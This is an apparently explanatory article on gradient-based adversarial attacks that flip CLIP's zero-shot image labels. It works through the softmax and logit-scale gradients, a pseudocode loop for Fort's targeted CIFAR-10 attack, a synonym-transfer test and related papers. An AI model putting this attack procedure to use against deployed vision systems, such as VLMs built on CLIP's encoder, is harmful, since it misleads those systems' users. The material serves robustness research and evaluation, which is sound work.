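# Pixel-level adversarial attacks on CLIP's zero-shot image classifier

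## How CLIP assigns labels, and what an adversarial example is

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in January 2021. It turns pictures and short texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. To classify a picture, someone types in a few candidate labels, and CLIP picks the one whose list is most similar to the picture's. An adversarial attack on this classifier makes small changes to the picture's pixels, calculated so that CLIP picks a wrong label while the picture looks much the same to a person.

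The weakness matters beyond labeling photographs because developers build CLIP's image encoder into other systems. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about pictures. Both process images with an unmodified CLIP encoder.

### Two encoders

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector called an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a piece of text. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, so a program can measure how closely they point in the same direction. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, give the dimensions of one released version, ViT-B/32. Its image encoder has 86 million parameters. It divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and processes them with a 12-layer transformer, the type of network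 used in today's language models. The text encoder is also a 12-layer transformer, and each encoder outputs 512 numbers.

OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images from the web and the captions that came with them. To collect the pairs, it ran about 500,000 search queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. Nobody sorted the images into classes. Such captions describe images loosely. For example, the diagram at the front of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, uses the caption "Pepper the aussie pup".

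CLIP's training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns by telling matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones. For each batch of N images and their N captions, the encoders embed the images and captions, and the program computes an N by N table of the similarity between every image and every caption. The N diagonal entries belong to the true pairs and the rest to mismatched pairs. For each image, the training loss treats the N captions as a multiple-choice question with one right answer, and it does the same for each caption with the N images. Adjusting the weights to lower this loss raises the diagonal similarities relative to the others.

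CLIP measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. This value could range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative value between an image and a caption, and generally saw values from roughly zero to roughly 0.4. Even a good caption therefore scores far below 1. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions of the space, which partly explains the low scores. Such a gap exists before training, when the weights are still random, and the contrastive loss preserves it. The loss only requires the right caption to score higher than the wrong ones, and the difference can be a few hundredths.

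### From an image to a label

Zero-shot classification puts the same comparison to a new use. "Zero-shot" means that the model has had no training on the labelled task in question. The user writes each candidate label into a short sentence, or prompt, such as "a photo of a frog". The text encoder embeds every prompt, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the program divides each embedding by its own length so that all have length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine. Write cₖ for the cosine between the image and the prompt for label k. The program multiplies each cosine by a fixed number, the logit scale, to get that label's logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

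pₖ = exp(100 · cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(100 · cⱼ)

CLIP assigns the label with the highest probability. The 100 is the logit scale of the released models, according to the documentation of OpenAI's *CLIP* code.

Suppose there are two labels, frog and cat, and a photograph of a frog has a cosine of 0.26 with "a photo of a frog" and 0.22 with "a photo of a cat" (these numbers are made up). Multiplying by the scale of 100 gives logits of 26 and 22. The softmax depends only on their difference, 4, so the probability of frog is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%. Without the scale, the same cosines would give 51%. The scale doesn't change which label is most probable, but it turns a small difference in cosine into a large difference in probability.

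Suppose someone alters the photograph so that the cosine for frog drops by 0.03 to 0.23 and the cosine for cat rises by 0.03 to 0.25. CLIP then labels the photograph "cat" with a probability of 88%.

Real outputs have margins of this order. In a sample result published by OpenAI, CLIP classifies an image from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and gives 65.31% to snake, 12.29% to turtle, and smaller amounts to the rest. The softmax formula implies that the cosine for snake was about 0.017 higher than the one for turtle. In another sample, CLIP gives 99.3% to "a diagram" over "a dog" and "a cat", yet the cosine for "a diagram" leads the runner-up by only about 0.055. High confidence from CLIP is therefore poor evidence that an image lies far from the boundary between two labels. A small cosine margin doesn't necessarily mean that the boundary is close in pixels, since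 that depends on how strongly the image encoder responds to small changes in its input.

### The test images

Many of the experiments on CLIP use CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled it. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap. For instance, "truck" covers only big trucks, and pickups are in neither "automobile" nor "truck". The set has 50,000 training images, which a zero-shot classifier does not need, and 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class. Random guessing would label 10% of the test images correctly.

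Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the model's preprocessing code enlarges each side sevenfold, filling in the new pixels by smooth interpolation. It then shifts and rescales the three colour channels. The encoder receives a blurry image of 150,528 numbers.

An attacker who changes the small original image controls 3,072 values, which interpolation then turns into the enlarged picture. Changing the enlarged picture directly gives the attacker 49 times as many values and allows patterns finer than any CIFAR-10 image contains. Results from two CIFAR-10 experiments are therefore not strictly comparable if one changes the originals and the other changes the enlarged pictures.

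### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The perturbation δ is the array of changes added to the original image x, so the model receives x + δ. For CLIP, Schlarmann and colleagues require that the label with the highest cosine differ from the true one, that the size of the perturbation not exceed a limit ε, and that the result still be a valid image, with no colour value below black or above full brightness.

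"Size" needs a definition, and two are common. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. A limit of 1/255 allows every value to move by one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, up or down.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²), which adds up the changes over the whole picture.

The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite order. Changing one black pixel of a CIFAR-10 image to white gives an L-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible, and an L2 norm of about 1.7. Shifting all 3,072 values by 10/255 gives a smaller L-infinity norm, about 0.04, but a larger L2 norm, about 2.2. Most adversarial work on CLIP uses L-infinity, which suits faint changes spread over the whole image. Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. For example, a faint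 pattern stands out more on a clear sky than on gravel, even though its norms are the same in both cases.

Attacks also differ in their goal and in what the attacker knows. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, such as "cat" for a picture of a frog. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, which is easier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a small change in each input value. Anyone can mount a white-box attack on CLIP because OpenAI published the weights. A black-box attacker can only send in images and observe the answers. All of these attacks alter pixel values by calculation, unlike a typographic attack, which places a written word in the picture.

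### From L-BFGS to the fast gradient sign method

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to look for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would make a network output a chosen label. For every network and sample they tested, they found one that was hard to see. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image "ostrich". The average distortion, on 64 examples, was 0.0065. Random noise was far less effective. A classifier of handwritten digits still got 51% right under noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on different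 data, so overfitting to one training set could not fully explain them.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation. If a score is a weighted sum of n input values, an attacker who may change each value by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The limit ε does not depend on the number of pixels, but the effect grows with it, so many invisible changes add up to a large one. Random changes, by contrast, mostly cancel out. With 150,528 input values and weights of equal magnitude, the aligned perturbation moves the score √n, or about 388, times as far as a typical random one of the same L-infinity size.

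A neural network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one over short distances for the same trick to work, with the gradient in place of the weights. That is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, which is low when the model with weights θ gives image x its true label y, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The attack computes this gradient once. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. A targeted attack uses the loss for the label the attacker wants and subtracts the change instead of adding it.

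A single step of this kind with ε = 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, changed how GoogLeNet, another large classifier, labeled a photograph. On CIFAR-10, a step with ε = 0.1 raised the error rate of a network trained for that dataset to 87.15%, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. (The 0.1 applies to rescaled images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it does not translate directly into a limit on the 0-to-1 scale.) Later attacks such as projected gradient descent take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

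### Why CLIP was an open case

By 2021 it was well established that ordinary image classifiers had this weakness. An ordinary classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, and its last layer contains one set of weights for each class. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2020) pointed out in *A Deep Dive into Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, a few months before CLIP appeared, that most studies had concerned such models. They then attacked an established model that recognises unseen classes through embeddings of their labels. CLIP differed from both kinds of model because it learned from free text, on a far larger scale and without a class list.

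This may have made CLIP more robust to natural distribution shifts, meaning unmodified images that differ in kind from the usual test photographs. CLIP did unusually well on such images in the CLIP paper's tests, and Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) later measured the same pattern in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. A standard ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, fell from 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet to 22.2% on sketches of the same kinds of object. CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image encoder started lower, at 59.9%, but fell only to 35.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of CLIP's advantage on natural shifts comes from overlap between its training data and the test images. Even taken at face value, these results are little evidence of robustness to adversarial examples, because an attacker searches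 for the model's worst case and nobody chose the sketches that way.

The formula for zero-shot classification suggested that CLIP would be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Once the user has chosen the prompts, their embeddings are constant. Wang and colleagues describe the text encoder as generating the weights of a linear classifier, which serves as the last layer on top of the image encoder. Every operation from the pixels to the probabilities is differentiable, so an attacker can compute ∇ₓJ for CLIP just as for AlexNet. CLIP's open vocabulary protects it only to the extent that the attacker does not know which labels the user will type, and even that protection fails if a perturbation made for "dog" also works for "hound".

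So nothing prevented the attack, but it was still unknown how small a perturbation would be enough and whether its effect would depend on the exact wording of the labels. About a week after CLIP's release, Fort investigated both questions in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, using a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 that took many small gradient steps.

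## Fort's January 2021 attack on CIFAR-10

Fort first measured how accurately the released CLIP model classifies unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The candidate labels were the ten class names, such as "airplane" and "deer", without an added phrase like "a photo of a". CLIP labelled 87.37% of the 10,000 test images correctly. ResNet20v1, a small convolutional network that Fort had trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation (a common aid to training), was slightly more accurate.

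Fort chose one of the other class names as the target and computed a cross-entropy loss towards it. This loss is −ln pₜ, where pₜ is the probability that CLIP gives the target label. The loss is about 4.0 when that probability is 1.8%, about 0.1 at 90%, and zero at 100%. At each step, the program computed the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each colour value, and moved all the values a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, which multiplies the gradient, was 0.1. Fort picked that number "at random", and it worked well enough. CLIP typically gave the target a probability above 90% in fewer than 100 steps.

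CLIP therefore has adversarial examples, and finding them takes little compute. Fort's demonstration runs in under five minutes on a free GPU. The 87.37% figure was measured over the whole test set, whereas the 90% and the 100 steps are Fort's summary of an unstated number of attempts.

### The gradient from the loss back to the pixels

The attack follows the gradient of a loss, as training does, but it changes the image instead of the network's weights. The gradient it uses, ∇L, therefore has one entry for every colour value in the image.

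The text embeddings stay constant during the attack. For the tests in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI ran the text encoder once per set of labels and reused the embeddings. An attacker can do the same and doesn't need to compute gradients through the text encoder.

Preprocessing turns the image x into the encoder's input z, and the encoder turns z into an embedding f. The program divides f by its length to get û, then takes the dot product of û with each text embedding wₖ to get the cosine cₖ. It multiplies the cosines by the logit scale s = 100 and applies the softmax. Backpropagation applies the chain rule to these operations in reverse order.

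**Softmax and logit scale.** The logarithm of the target's probability is

log pₜ = s·cₜ − log Σⱼ exp(s·cⱼ)

Differentiating the logarithm of a sum weights each term's derivative by that term's share of the sum, and in a softmax the shares are the probabilities themselves. Therefore

∇L = −s (∇cₜ − Σₖ pₖ ∇cₖ)

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the bracket also equals the sum of pₖ(∇cₜ − ∇cₖ) over all the labels other than the target. Each step thus raises the target's cosine relative to those of its rivals, and it weights each rival by the probability that CLIP currently gives it. A photograph that CLIP is sure shows a frog gets pushed almost entirely away from "frog". With only two labels, the target and one other label o, the formula shrinks to

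∇L = −s (1 − pₜ)(∇cₜ − ∇cₒ)

**Normalisation.** Dividing by the length of f makes the derivative of each cosine

∂cₖ/∂f = (wₖ − cₖ û) / ‖f‖

The subtraction removes the part of wₖ that points along the image embedding f. Moving f in that direction would only lengthen it, which doesn't affect the cosine. Most of wₖ remains, because CLIP's text and image embeddings are far from parallel. At a cosine of 0.22, the remaining vector has 97.6% of the original length.

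For the ViT-B/32 encoder, the derivatives of the 512 embedding entries with respect to the 150,528 input values form a matrix J with about 77 million entries. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, multiplies the transpose of J by a given vector layer by layer, without writing out J. Each step of the attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the encoder.

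**Preprocessing.** Enlarging a picture by interpolation is linear: each new pixel is a weighted sum of nearby old ones. If R is the matrix of those weights, then z = (Rx − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are fixed numbers for each colour channel. According to OpenCLIP's *image preprocessing*, part of the documentation of an open-source version of CLIP, the values of μ for red, green and blue are about 0.481, 0.458 and 0.408, and those of σ are 0.269, 0.261 and 0.276. Going backwards, the program divides by σ and multiplies by the transpose of R, so that each original pixel collects the gradients of all the enlarged pixels it helped to make. The whole chain for one cosine is

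∇cₖ = Rᵀ [ Jᵀ(wₖ − cₖ û) / (σ‖f‖) ]

The obstacles are programming problems. The sample code in OpenAI's repository runs the model with gradient recording switched off, so an attacker has to delete the line that does this. The supplied preprocessing function takes an ordinary image object and resizes it outside the part of the program that PyTorch, the library that runs CLIP, can differentiate. The attacker must therefore either rewrite the resizing as a differentiable operation or attack the enlarged image it produces.

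### The attack as a procedure

The version below works on the small original image, with colour values from 0 to 1.

```
W ← text embeddings of the labels, each scaled to length 1
x' ← x
for step = 0, 1, ..., 100:
    z ← (enlarge(x') − μ) / σ
    f ← image_encoder(z)
    c ← W · f / ‖f‖
    p ← softmax(100 · c)
    if p[target] > 0.9:
        return x'                      (success)
    L ← −log p[target]
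    g ← gradient of L with respect to x'
    x' ← x' − 0.1 · g
    x' ← clip(x', 0, 1)
return failure
```

The clipping line sets any value below 0 (black) to 0 and any value above 1 (full brightness) to 1. Fort's post does not mention clipping and sets no fixed stopping point, so the updates continue until the target's probability is as high as the attacker would like. A later paper that Fort co-authored, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), specifies both details. Its method takes steps that increase the logarithm of a class's probability, clips every value to between 0 and 1 after each step, and stops once the probability exceeds 0.9. It starts from random noise rather than a photograph, but the loop is the same.

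Benchmarks also add a line of code that brings the perturbation back within a fixed budget. The loss itself does not penalize large changes, so without that line, any resemblance between the altered image and the original is due to the label flipping before the pixels have changed much.

An 8-bit picture file stores colour values in steps of 1/255, so rounding erases any change of less than half a step. An attacker who wants to save the result as a file therefore has to round the image and run CLIP on it again to check that the attack still works.

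The post does not give the resolution at which Fort changed the pixels or the scale of the values that the program changed, and both affect how much a learning rate of 0.1 changes the image. If the program changed the encoder's input z, after the division by σ, the change in colour would be 13 to 15 times smaller, depending on the channel, than if it had applied the same rate to the enlarged image's colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. This is because dividing by σ stretches the colour values, so a given change in z is a smaller change in colour, and the gradient with respect to z is also smaller. The clipping limits would differ too: for red, black is −1.79 and full brightness is 1.93. Salvatore and colleagues specify the resolution in their own CIFAR-style test of CLIP, in which they changed a 32 by 32 image and then enlarged it.

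### The frog, two steps on

Take the made-up photograph of a frog from before, with a cosine of 0.26 for "frog" and 0.22 for "cat", and let "cat" be the target. Its probability is 1.8%. Write D for the lead of "cat" over "frog", which starts at −0.04. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 changes D by approximately

0.1 · 100 · (1 − pₜ) · ‖∇D‖²

Here ‖∇D‖ measures how strongly the lead responds to the pixels. If it stays constant at 0.05, each step adds 0.025 · (1 − pₜ) to the lead.

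At the start, 1 − pₜ is 0.982, so the first step adds 0.0246 to the lead, bringing it to −0.0154. The probability of "cat" rises from 1.8% to 17.6%, but CLIP still labels the photograph "frog". The second step adds 0.0206, which brings the lead to 0.0052 and the probability of "cat" to 62.6%, so CLIP now labels the photograph "cat".

Reaching 90% takes three more steps, which get shorter as 1 − pₜ shrinks. All five steps point the same way in this simplified example, so the sizes of the changes are easy to compare. The flip requires D to rise by 0.04, while a probability of 90% requires a rise of 0.062 and therefore a perturbation about 55% larger. An attack that runs until CLIP is confident changes the image more than the flip requires.

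### Following the probability or its logarithm

Two months later Fort, in *Pixels still beat text*, described the attack with a small difference. The program takes the derivative of the target's probability itself, without the logarithm, and changes the image until the label flips. The two gradients are closely related:

∇pₜ = pₜ ∇log pₜ

Since pₜ is a positive number, both gradients point in exactly the same direction and only their lengths differ. For the unaltered frog, pₜ is 1.8%, so the gradient of the probability is about 56 times smaller. The difference shrinks as the attack succeeds. With two labels, the numbers that multiply ∇cₜ − ∇cₒ are these:

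| Probability of the target | Following log pₜ | Following pₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 98.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 |

The logarithm gives the longest steps when CLIP assigns the target label a low probability. With the plain probability, the steps start short, are longest around 50%, and then shorten again. In the frog example, with the learning rate still at 0.1, the first step on the plain probability raises "cat" only from 1.80% to 1.88%. The label flips at step 27 instead of step 2, and the probability passes 90% at step 32 instead of step 5. A larger learning rate would make up for much of this difference. The photograph is equally robust against both versions, so the number of steps is not a reliable measure of robustness.

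The difference disappears in attacks that use only the sign of the gradient. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) gives the update now usual for CLIP under an L-infinity limit, which is a series of FGSM-like sign steps of fixed size α. Multiplying the gradient by 56, or by any positive number, does not change its signs. If the entries of ∇D in the frog example all had the same magnitude, a sign step of 1/255 on the 3,072 original values would add about 0.011 to the lead, and the fourth step would flip the label under either version. The one exception is an entry so small that the computer rounds it to zero, since zero has no sign.

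That exception is a problem for some untargeted attacks, which often raise −log p_y, where y is the true label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the gradient of this loss vanishes as p_y approaches 1. For the frog, the untargeted gradient carries the factor 1 − p_y, which is 0.018, while the gradient of Fort's targeted loss carries 1 − pₜ, which is 0.982. The gradient in Fort's January version is therefore strongest when the usual untargeted gradient is close to zero.

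### What the logit scale changes

The logit scale is easy to leave out of a description of CLIP because it never changes which label scores highest. Papers also write it in different ways. *ATAC* (2025), for example, divides the cosines by a temperature, typically 0.01, which is the same as multiplying them by 100. Leaving the factor out has several consequences for anyone computing gradients.

Without the scale, high probabilities are unreachable. A target's cosine can exceed a rival's by at most 2 (1 against −1), which would give the target a probability of only 88% with two labels and 45% with ten. Fort's figure of more than 90% on CIFAR-10 therefore implies that the program included the scale, or something like it. With the scale at 100, a target reaches 90% with a lead of only 0.022 over a single rival, or 0.044 over nine equally close rivals.

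The gradient also shrinks. With two labels, it keeps its direction, so sign steps are unaffected, but a plain gradient step with the same learning rate becomes much shorter. At the start of the frog example, the factor multiplying ∇cₜ − ∇cₒ falls from 98.2 to 0.51.

With more than two labels, the scale also changes the direction of the attack. If the frog photograph has a third label, "truck", with a cosine of 0.18, CLIP at a scale of 100 assigns 98.2% to "frog", 1.8% to "cat" and 0.03% to "truck". The attack towards "cat" therefore mainly raises "cat" relative to "frog". Without the scale, the probabilities are 35%, 33% and 32%, and nearly half of the weight goes to widening the lead "cat" already has over "truck".

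*Logit Margin Matters* (2023), a study of attacks that transfer from one network to another, finds that when the temperature is large, the cross-entropy gradient approaches the gradient of the target's logit alone, divided by the temperature. The derivation assumes that the classes' weight vectors sum to roughly zero, as they do for the ImageNet classifiers in that study. If an ordinary photograph has a clearly positive cosine with every label, CLIP's text embeddings cannot cancel in this way, and the average of the other labels' embeddings stays in the gradient.

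Some later work uses only the image's cosine similarity to the target text. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes an attack on CLIP as a search for the perturbation that most increases the score for one target text, without any rival labels. The attacker therefore doesn't need to guess which other labels a user will type. But this is a less direct way to flip a label, since a change that makes the image of a frog more similar to "cat" may also make it more similar to "frog".

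The logits' scale can also be too large. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on 1,000 test images, then repeated the attack with the network's logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. It succeeded much more often with the divided logits, although the division does not change the network's answer on any image. This problem is called gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them.

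CLIP mostly avoids the same problem, despite its scale of 100, because its cosines are so close together. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 when the winning logit leads by about 17, which at CLIP's scale is a cosine lead of 0.17. The confident "diagram" prediction in OpenAI's sample had a cosine lead of about 0.055.

Croce and Hein's remedy is a loss that divides the gap between the true label's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both gaps by 100, so the loss doesn't change. They compared losses on 43 networks with defences against L-infinity attacks. Under the standard setting that was most often the strongest, average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the new loss, so the choice of loss alone can hide several percentage points of vulnerability.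 *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that training image classifiers at a high temperature makes them far more robust to untargeted gradient attacks, but weak gradients could produce the same result.

### A run on CLIP beside a model built to resist

Fort published a typical number of steps but no record of the probabilities along the way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, printed such a record for a targeted attack on CLIP and on XCiT-L12, a transformer from RobustBench, a leaderboard of models with defences against adversarial examples. These are the probabilities of the true label and of the target:

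| Step | CLIP, true | CLIP, target | XCiT-L12, true | XCiT-L12, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 0.5% | 74.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 50.8% | 9.9% | 40.7% | 20.1% |
| 40 | 40.1% | 13.6% | 25.6% | 31.2% |
| 60 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 14.1% | 47.6% |
| 80 | 18.1% | 33.4% | 13.4% | 52.1% |

The target label overtook the true label between steps 20 and 40 on XCiT-L12, and between steps 60 and 80 on CLIP. Zhang and colleagues conclude that CLIP was more robust than XCiT-L12, but note that the attack also succeeds on CLIP if it continues.

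The models' starting odds undermine that conclusion. CLIP began with odds of about 130 to 1 for the true label over the target, compared with 10 to 1 for XCiT-L12. The attack cut CLIP's odds by a factor of 25 in the first 20 steps and about 240 over all 80, compared with 5 and about 40 for XCiT-L12. By this measure, the attack made faster progress against CLIP but had further to go. However, the run cannot rank the two models, because a larger logit scale makes the odds more extreme, so odds are not a fair way to compare them.

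Zhang and colleagues call the attack FGSM, though the original FGSM takes a single step, and they do not state the dataset, step size or perturbation limit for this comparison. The printed losses for CLIP also do not match the printed probabilities. At step 80, a target probability of 33.35% corresponds to a cross-entropy of 1.10, but the table lists 1.54. The run is useful for showing how an attack proceeds, but it is weak evidence that CLIP resists one. On CIFAR-10, *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that undefended CLIP's accuracy falls from 85.08% to 0.00% after ten attack steps with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

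### Why a target is never far away

Fort could apparently make the classifier assign an image any of the other nine labels. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation based on what they call a model's perceptual manifold for a concept, the set of all images that the model confidently assigns to that concept. If this set extends in nearly every direction of the space of possible images, then a photograph of anything lies close to it.

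They had found such sets in a network trained on fixed class labels, and turned to CLIP to see whether a model trained differently has them too. Fort's 2021 attack, which they cite, suggested that it might. To explore the set for CLIP, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the image's cosine similarity with a text such as "a photo of a cat" reached 0.6. Real pictures of cats reach only about 0.3 with this kind of text, and random noise already gets about 0.25. The finished images still look like noise to people.

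They then measured in how many directions the finished images vary, using the participation ratio:

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The λᵢ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the number of dimensions if the images vary equally in all of them. For 32 by 32 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, the ratio was 2,650 for CLIP's "cat" and 10 for real pictures of cats. For full-size inputs, it exceeded 135,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Replacing the description with a string of random letters gave practically the same result.

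The contrast is very large, but part of it comes from the method. Each run starts from its own random noise, which already varies in every direction, and if the path to the threshold is short, most of that variation remains at the end. A high participation ratio may then result from how easily the gradient leads to the target rather than being an independent cause of it. The theory has stronger support from 18 other networks, among which the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets that lay farther from random starting points. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues report the dimensions but not the distances.

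### What Fort did not measure

Fort set no limit on the perturbation in the January experiment. The post describes the altered images as perceptually similar to the originals, a judgement made by eye, and gives neither an L-infinity nor an L2 norm. It also gives no success rate over the 10,000 test images, only the word "typically", which could mean nearly all attempts or a comfortable majority. Nor does it establish whether some pairs of labels are harder than others.

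The number of steps cannot replace these missing figures, because it depends on the learning rate, on whether the attack uses the probability or its logarithm, and on the units of the pixels. Croce and Hein warn more generally against judging an attack by its number of iterations, because with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off after a few iterations.

A year later, Fort did report the size of the pixel changes, for an attack on a different use of CLIP. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), CLIP uses the class names to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the detector ranks a random out-of-distribution image as more foreign than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gets 50%. CLIP scored 94.68%. After an attack on 128 of the CIFAR-10 images that changed no pixel value by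 more than 1/255, it scored below 10%, so it ranked most pairs the wrong way round.

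## Fort's synonym test: other words for the target class

Fort tested whether an attack still works when the labels are reworded. Fort altered images using one list of labels, then had CLIP classify them using a second list, which replaced each label with a word or phrase of similar meaning. In one example, the attack altered a picture of an airplane until CLIP labelled it "frog", and CLIP labelled the same altered picture "toad" when using the second list.

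Another example used descriptions instead of synonyms. CLIP matched an unaltered picture of an airplane to "vehicle that flies in the air". After an attack towards "deer", it matched the picture to "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", although the attack had not used those words.

Fort reports that long descriptions worked "to a much lower extent" than synonyms. He gives no success rate for either, so the examples show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

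Ordinary classifiers can't be tested with synonyms, so the test provided a new kind of evidence. Fort concluded that the attack makes the image look like the target class to the model, rather than exploiting a quirk of one label.

### What the text embeddings explain by themselves

A simpler explanation is that "toad" and "frog" may have similar text embeddings, so moving an image's embedding towards one would also move it towards the other, whatever the pixels contain.

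Let t be the embedding of "frog" and s the embedding of "toad", both scaled to length 1, and let a be the cosine between them. Then s splits into a part along t and a part at right angles to it:

s = a · t + √(1 − a²) · n

Here n is a vector of length 1 at right angles to t. It represents whatever distinguishes "toad" from "frog". Taking the dot product with the image embedding û gives the image's cosine with "toad":

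cos(û, s) = a · c + √(1 − a²) · h

where c is the image's cosine with "frog" and h is its dot product with n. The attack raises c. If h stays the same, the cosine with "toad" rises by a times as much. CLIP picks "toad" from the new list if

a · c + √(1 − a²) · h > cᵣ for every other label r on that list.

Suppose an attack on a picture of an airplane raises the image embedding's cosine with "frog" from 0.20 to 0.28 and lowers its cosine with "airplane" from 0.26 to 0.22 (all numbers in this example are made up). The second list contains "toad", which starts at 0.19, and "aircraft", which starts at 0.25. Each has a cosine of 0.8 with the label it replaces. If the attack doesn't change the image embedding's dot product with the part of each new label's embedding that is perpendicular to the old label's, "toad" rises by 0.064 to 0.254 and "aircraft" falls by 0.032 to 0.218. CLIP now classifies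 the picture as "toad", with a probability of 97% if these are the only two labels.

If both synonyms are replaced with long descriptions that start at the same values but have a cosine of only 0.2 with the original labels, the value for the frog description rises to 0.206 and the value for the airplane description falls to 0.242. CLIP still classifies the image as an airplane, which fits the weaker results Fort saw with descriptions.

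However, a high cosine between synonyms is not enough for the attack to carry over from one to the other. CLIP's text embeddings lie in their own region of the space, so even unrelated labels may have similar embeddings. If a rival label has a cosine of b with "frog", the attack raises the rival's score too, and "toad" gains on it by only (a − b) times the rise in c. The value of h can also change, because the attack can move the image embedding only by changing pixels, and a change that raises c will usually move the embedding in other directions too.

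The post gives no cosine similarity for "frog" and "toad", or for "deer" and its description. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of cosine similarity to filter class descriptions. It gives illustrative values of 0.8 for an accurate description of a dog and 0.2 for "a winged mythical creature". The real values would be easy to compute, since they require only the text encoder.

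The two explanations are partly compatible. For CLIP, an image resembles a frog if its embedding is close to that of "frog", and the attack is designed to produce such an embedding. The text encoder presumably learned from captions that toads and frogs are alike, so the synonym test reflects learned meaning. But that meaning could lie entirely in the text encoder, so the test cannot show that the altered pixels contain anything characteristic of frogs.

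CLIP can also assign high similarity to an image and a prompt when the image doesn't depict what the prompt describes. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* describes single images that score highly for many widely varying prompts, though people find them unrecognisable or unrelated to the prompts. One image could hardly depict everything those prompts describe.

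### Tests of transfer between prompts

In 2026, Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured how often an attack made with one wording works with another. They altered images from six ImageNet animal classes to lower their similarity to "A photo of a {label}", with the true class filled in. The similarity fell for 100% of the images. They then scored the same images with two other methods. CuPL compares an image with descriptions written by a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill", and similarity fell for 64.8% of the images. WCA compares patches of the image with such descriptions, and similarity fell for 28.6%. Some altered images matched the descriptions better than the originals did.

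A perturbation unrelated to the descriptions might still lower the score about half the time, so 64.8% indicates weak transfer. The WCA figure is harder to interpret because cutting the image into patches may disrupt the perturbation, whatever the wording.

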